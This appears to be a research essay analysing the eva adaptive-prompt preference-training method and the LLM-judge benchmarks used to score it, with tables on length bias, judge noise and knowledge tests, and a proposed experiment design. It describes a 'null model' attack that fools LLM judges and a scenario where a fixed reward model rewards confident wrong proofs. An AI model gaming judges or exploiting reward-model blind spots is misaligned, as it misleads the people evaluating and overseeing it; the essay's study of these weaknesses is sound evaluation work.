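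The two closest reports from large developers don't show a frontier developer using adaptive prompts in preference training. Most of eva's developers work at Google DeepMind, but their paper describes an experiment on an open model, not the training of Gemini, and it calls a fixed reward model standard practice in industry. Amazon's Rufus-Air team selected prompts by the solver's success rate only in stages with more reliable rewards, and used existing conversations in the stage with a learned reward model.

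### How the benchmarks produce scores

All three of eva's main benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, but they turn its verdicts into scores differently.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 80 two-turn conversations | 500 difficult user queries |
| Judge's task | Compare the response with a baseline model's | Rate each response from 1 to 10 | Compare the response with one from an early GPT-4 |
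| Main score | Length-controlled win rate | Average rating | Weighted win rate |

AlpacaEval's instructions come from five older test sets, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists. They include the Vicuna and Koala questions, on which Language Self-Play did unusually well and badly respectively. To control for length, AlpacaEval fits a statistical model to the judge's preferences. In simplified form,

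$$P(\text{judge prefers solver}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta L),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $b$ is the effect of length and $a$ is everything else. The controlled win rate is $\sigma(a)$, the model's prediction for responses of equal length. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and the length term $b\,\Delta L$ is 0.1. The raw win rate is then 57.4% and the controlled one 55.0%. If another round of training only makes the responses longer and raises the length term to 0.25, the raw win rate goes up to 61.1% and the controlled one stays at 55.0%.

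MT-Bench doesn't compare answers with a baseline response, so its scores depend on how generous the judge is. For some questions, the judge sees a reference answer. The ratings can expose errors. In one of the paper's examples, a number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and the user asks for the remainder when twice the number is divided by 4. The solver answered 2 before eva and 0, the correct answer, after it.

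In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, which they sorted into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each query had, including specificity, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The researchers discarded queries with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two queries from each of 250 remaining topics.

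The Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution to a query before comparing the two responses. It chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, then repeats the comparison with the responses in reverse order, which produces 1,000 verdicts per solver. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win.

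An Arena-Hard score therefore depends on how strongly the solver wins or loses each comparison, as well as how often it wins. A solver can gain points by making responses that were already better look much better. Suppose the verdicts are 300 strong wins, 250 slight wins, 100 ties, 200 slight losses and 150 strong losses. The weighted win rate is 1,200 out of 1,900, or 63.2%. If 50 of the slight wins become strong wins, the rate rises to 65.0%, although the solver wins the same comparisons.

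Arena-Hard's selection criteria also overlap with eva's instructions for rewriting prompts, which are to add constraints, specific details and reasoning steps. The solver therefore trains on prompts that are more like Arena-Hard's than the original prompts were. This is a reasonable way to improve on difficult requests, but the gain on Arena-Hard is probably larger than the gain on ordinary requests.

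### What agreement with human users establishes

Li and colleagues compared each benchmark's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 93% for Arena-Hard, 92% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 90% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard also separated 87% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 23% for MT-Bench, so a small difference on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

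High correlations like these are good evidence that the benchmarks can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they can compare one model before and after training. If true quality across a group of models has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's bias towards each model varies independently with a standard deviation of 4, scores would still correlate with quality at about 0.93, although errors of 4 points would be common.

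Training can also increase the bias. If the reward model and the benchmark judge both give higher scores to long, well-formatted responses, training will push the solver toward them, and the resulting benchmark gains will look like better quality. Chatbot Arena doesn't fully solve this, because its users may also prefer a polished response to a correct one when they can't check the answer.

### Gaming, style and noisy verdicts

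*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) introduced an attack on LLM judges, a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The longest RLOO run with eva's default settings scored 61.0%, 62.4% and 9.09 on the same benchmarks. The attack shows that a high score alone can't establish that responses are good, and that length control offers little protection against other weaknesses of the judge. It doesn't suggest that eva's solver cheats, because the null response was designed to fool the judge.

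Style can also affect scores without any attempt to cheat. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had four judge models score responses separately for style and overall quality, and found an average correlation of 0.999 between the two scores. That doesn't prove that style causes the overall score, since good responses may also have good style. As a remedy, the paper proposed SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. *LiveBench* (2024), which introduced another benchmark with known answers, found that two GPT-4 models did much better on Arena-Hard than on its own questions, probably because GPT-4 was also Arena-Hard's judge.

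Later work suggests that these problems persist. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias from 0.10 to 0.76 on its scale before correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on text with little Markdown formatting. The official setup for the second version of Arena-Hard corrects for length and Markdown, according to *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running benchmarks with LLM judges. This correction extends the regression above to more features. It can't remove the effect of features it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone, and it may remove real improvements if better responses also tend to be longer.

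Judges are also inconsistent. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same 500 prompts and pairs of responses, with the temperature set to zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Most of these changes were on close comparisons, and they roughly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

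Changing the judge had similar effects. In an earlier experiment by Yorke, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same overall score as GPT-4.1 but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4 points. The study has no human labels for these comparisons, so it can't show which judge was right. It also tested only one pair of models, chosen because they were closely matched.

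Noise of about one point could explain eva's smallest leads, such as its 0.3-point lead over new human prompts, but not the 8.5-point gain from a round of offline eva. Bias could explain part of that gain, because averaging repeated judgments doesn't remove an error that affects every run.

### How much of eva's gain is length?

eva's solver writes longer responses as its Arena-Hard score rises. The second column gives the average length of its responses on that benchmark, presumably in tokens.

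| Solver | Average length | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 544 | 41.3 | – | 47.1 |
| After one round of DPO | 651 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| After a second round, eva | 733 | 60.1 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| After a second round, new human prompts | 718 | 59.8 | – | 55.7 |

In the eva round, the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 3.9 points, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3, so controlling for length removes more than 90% of the gain. The first round of DPO, however, raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, so the training can improve more than length.

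Ye and colleagues don't report an Arena-Hard score with style control, so it isn't clear how much of the 8.5-point gain would remain with it. Harder requests often need longer answers, so correcting for length might unfairly penalise a response that covers more of the task. But the solver trained on new human prompts also wrote longer responses and scored almost the same, so any effect of the extra length on the score doesn't seem to be specific to adaptive prompts.

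The paper's offline tables report response length and Arena-Hard score for 20 solvers, including the original model and runs with different rewriting methods. Across these solvers, the correlation between length and score is 0.92. As scores fell from 53.2% to 46.8% during training on 20,000 human prompts per round, responses also shortened from 625 to 564 tokens.

But length doesn't explain all of the gains. Among the 15 solvers that average more than 700 tokens, the correlation between length and score is only about 0.5. With 20,000 prompts per round, eva's score rose from 59.5% to 61.4% over three rounds while average length fell from 826 to 791 tokens. Most plausibly, longer responses account for a good part of the early gains, and later rounds improved something else by a smaller amount.

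### Tests of knowledge and reasoning

Ye and colleagues also tested the solver on questions with known answers. The scores below are for the DPO experiments.

| Test | What it measures | Original Gemma | One round of DPO | After eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 52.08 | 52.63 | 53.03 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 24.64 | 24.56 | 24.26 |
| GSM-Plus | Altered versions of GSM8K problems | 18.62 | 18.50 | 17.96 |
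| MuSR, team allocation | Reasoning in several steps | 38.80 | 38.40 | 38.40 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 34.76 | 34.76 | 34.15 |
| WMDP | Knowledge relevant to weapons | 58.62 | 58.45 | 58.40 |

Arena-Hard rose by almost 19 points, but every score in this table changed by less than one point. Between DPO and eva, the difference is four questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and five out of 817 on TruthfulQA. The changes in the SPPO experiments are also small and go in both directions.

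Ye and colleagues present the flat MMLU-Pro score as a success, since eva maintained the solver's performance on other tasks. Alignment training usually aims to make a model use its existing abilities more helpfully, and preference training can damage those abilities. A flat score is therefore a good result, especially as there is little reason to expect the solver to learn new facts from comparing its own responses.

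The reply works less well for TruthfulQA. Avoiding falsehoods is part of what most people mean by alignment, so an alignment method that makes no difference to it is at least incomplete. More generally, flat scores show that eva didn't do much harm on these tests, but they aren't evidence that its solver is better aligned.

The mathematics results also fit poorly with other claims about eva. Ye and colleagues report that eva's training prompts shift towards mathematics and coding over successive rounds, and that MT-Bench ratings in mathematics, coding and reasoning gradually improve. MT-Bench has only ten conversations in each of its eight categories. If the solver were getting better at mathematics, one would expect its score on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K to rise, but it fell slightly.

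I wouldn't rely much on this test, though. A score of 24.6% on school mathematics seems far too low for a model that a judge often prefers to an early GPT-4 on technical requests. The scoring may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, which could also hide an improvement. A retest that accepted any correct final answer would be easy to run and would help show whether the extra wins on Arena-Hard come from more correct answers or from fuller explanations of the same answers.

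### Why a fixed reward model can't test reliable supervision

In eva, the same reward model selects prompts and labels the training pairs, and it stays fixed while the prompts change. An improvement in the solver's benchmark score shows that the reward model and the benchmark's judge agree about the change, but not that either would pick the better response on a task that people can't judge.

Suppose the solver writes two proofs of a difficult theorem, one correct but terse and the other clear and confident but with a subtle mistake. A reward model that misses the mistake scores the second proof higher. eva then counts the score difference as regret, makes the prompt more likely to be rewritten, and trains the solver to prefer the wrong proof. If GPT-4 also misses the mistake, the benchmark score goes up, and no part of the process would reveal that the solver had become worse.

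The Arena-Hard judge's own solution helps it grade answers only when that solution is right. *LiveBench* found preliminary evidence that models that struggle to solve hard logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems also struggle to tell whether someone else's answer is correct. If this holds more widely, LLM judges will be least reliable on tasks beyond their ability, where people would most need their help.

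As training continues and eva's prompts become more complex, more of them may be too difficult for the reward model to score accurately. Updating the reward model with new human labels would help with prompts that are unfamiliar to it, but not with prompts where the labellers can't tell which response is better. Those prompts would need another way to check responses, such as a formal proof check or the result of an experiment.

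### A more convincing test

To test continued training and lasting gains, researchers could start from one solver and compare four kinds of further training:

| Training prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The original prompts, with new responses | Measures the effect of extra training |
| New human prompts | Measures what collecting more prompts would achieve |
| Rewrites of randomly chosen prompts | Measures the effect of rewriting without adaptation |
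| Rewrites of prompts with large reward gaps | Measures the full adaptive method |

Each version should get the same total compute, including the compute used to choose and write prompts. An offline eva round uses half of its responses to measure reward gaps, so the human-prompt control could train on 20,000 new prompts instead of 10,000. Writing prompts could also take a lot of compute if the writer is a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro.

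Each version needs several training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds, five runs per version would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two versions. That would be just small enough to detect the 2.6 points that eva seemed to gain from choosing prompts by reward gap. Yorke's results suggest that the judge should also score each solver several times.

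The experiment should cover at least three model sizes, for example the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It should test whether the lead over the controls persists as the solver grows, rather than whether larger solvers score higher. The prompt writer should be the solver itself in some runs and a fixed stronger model in others. If most of the benefit comes from using a stronger writer, the lead may shrink as the solver's ability approaches the writer's.

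For the main evaluation, people should compare responses from the adaptive solver and the other solver without knowing which solver wrote each one. If they prefer the adaptive solver 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 53% preference with the same probability would take about 2,200. The researchers should also score the responses with a reward model that was not used in training and that preferably learned from different preference data. If the adaptive solver scores higher only on the reward model used to train it, it has probably learned that model's biases.

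The test prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, not just difficult technical queries. However, when Li and colleagues drew 250 random prompts from WildChat, the resulting model ranking had a correlation of only 46% with the human ranking, compared with 92% for a set they had filtered for difficulty. A random sample would therefore need to be much larger, and it would help to report results on difficult prompts separately.

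Kim and colleagues meet some of these conditions, since they trained on natural WildChat prompts and evaluated with judges that had no role in training. In that setting, their version of eva beat ordinary training on fixed prompts by only about half a point. But they trained each model once, tested the benchmark gains at only one size, and used no human raters.

Testing whether supervision is reliable requires a separate experiment, because even careful human raters can't determine this on tasks they can't judge. Researchers could train the solver on difficult problems with known answers, but hide those answers from the reward model, the prompt writer and the people who label preferences. They would choose problems on which non-experts pick the correct response little more often than chance, and measure both the reward and the true accuracy after each round. If the reward rose while accuracy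 stayed flat, supervision would have failed, however well the solver did on Arena-Hard. If accuracy kept rising as the adaptive prompts became harder, that would be evidence that the reward model could supervise answers its human labellers couldn't judge.
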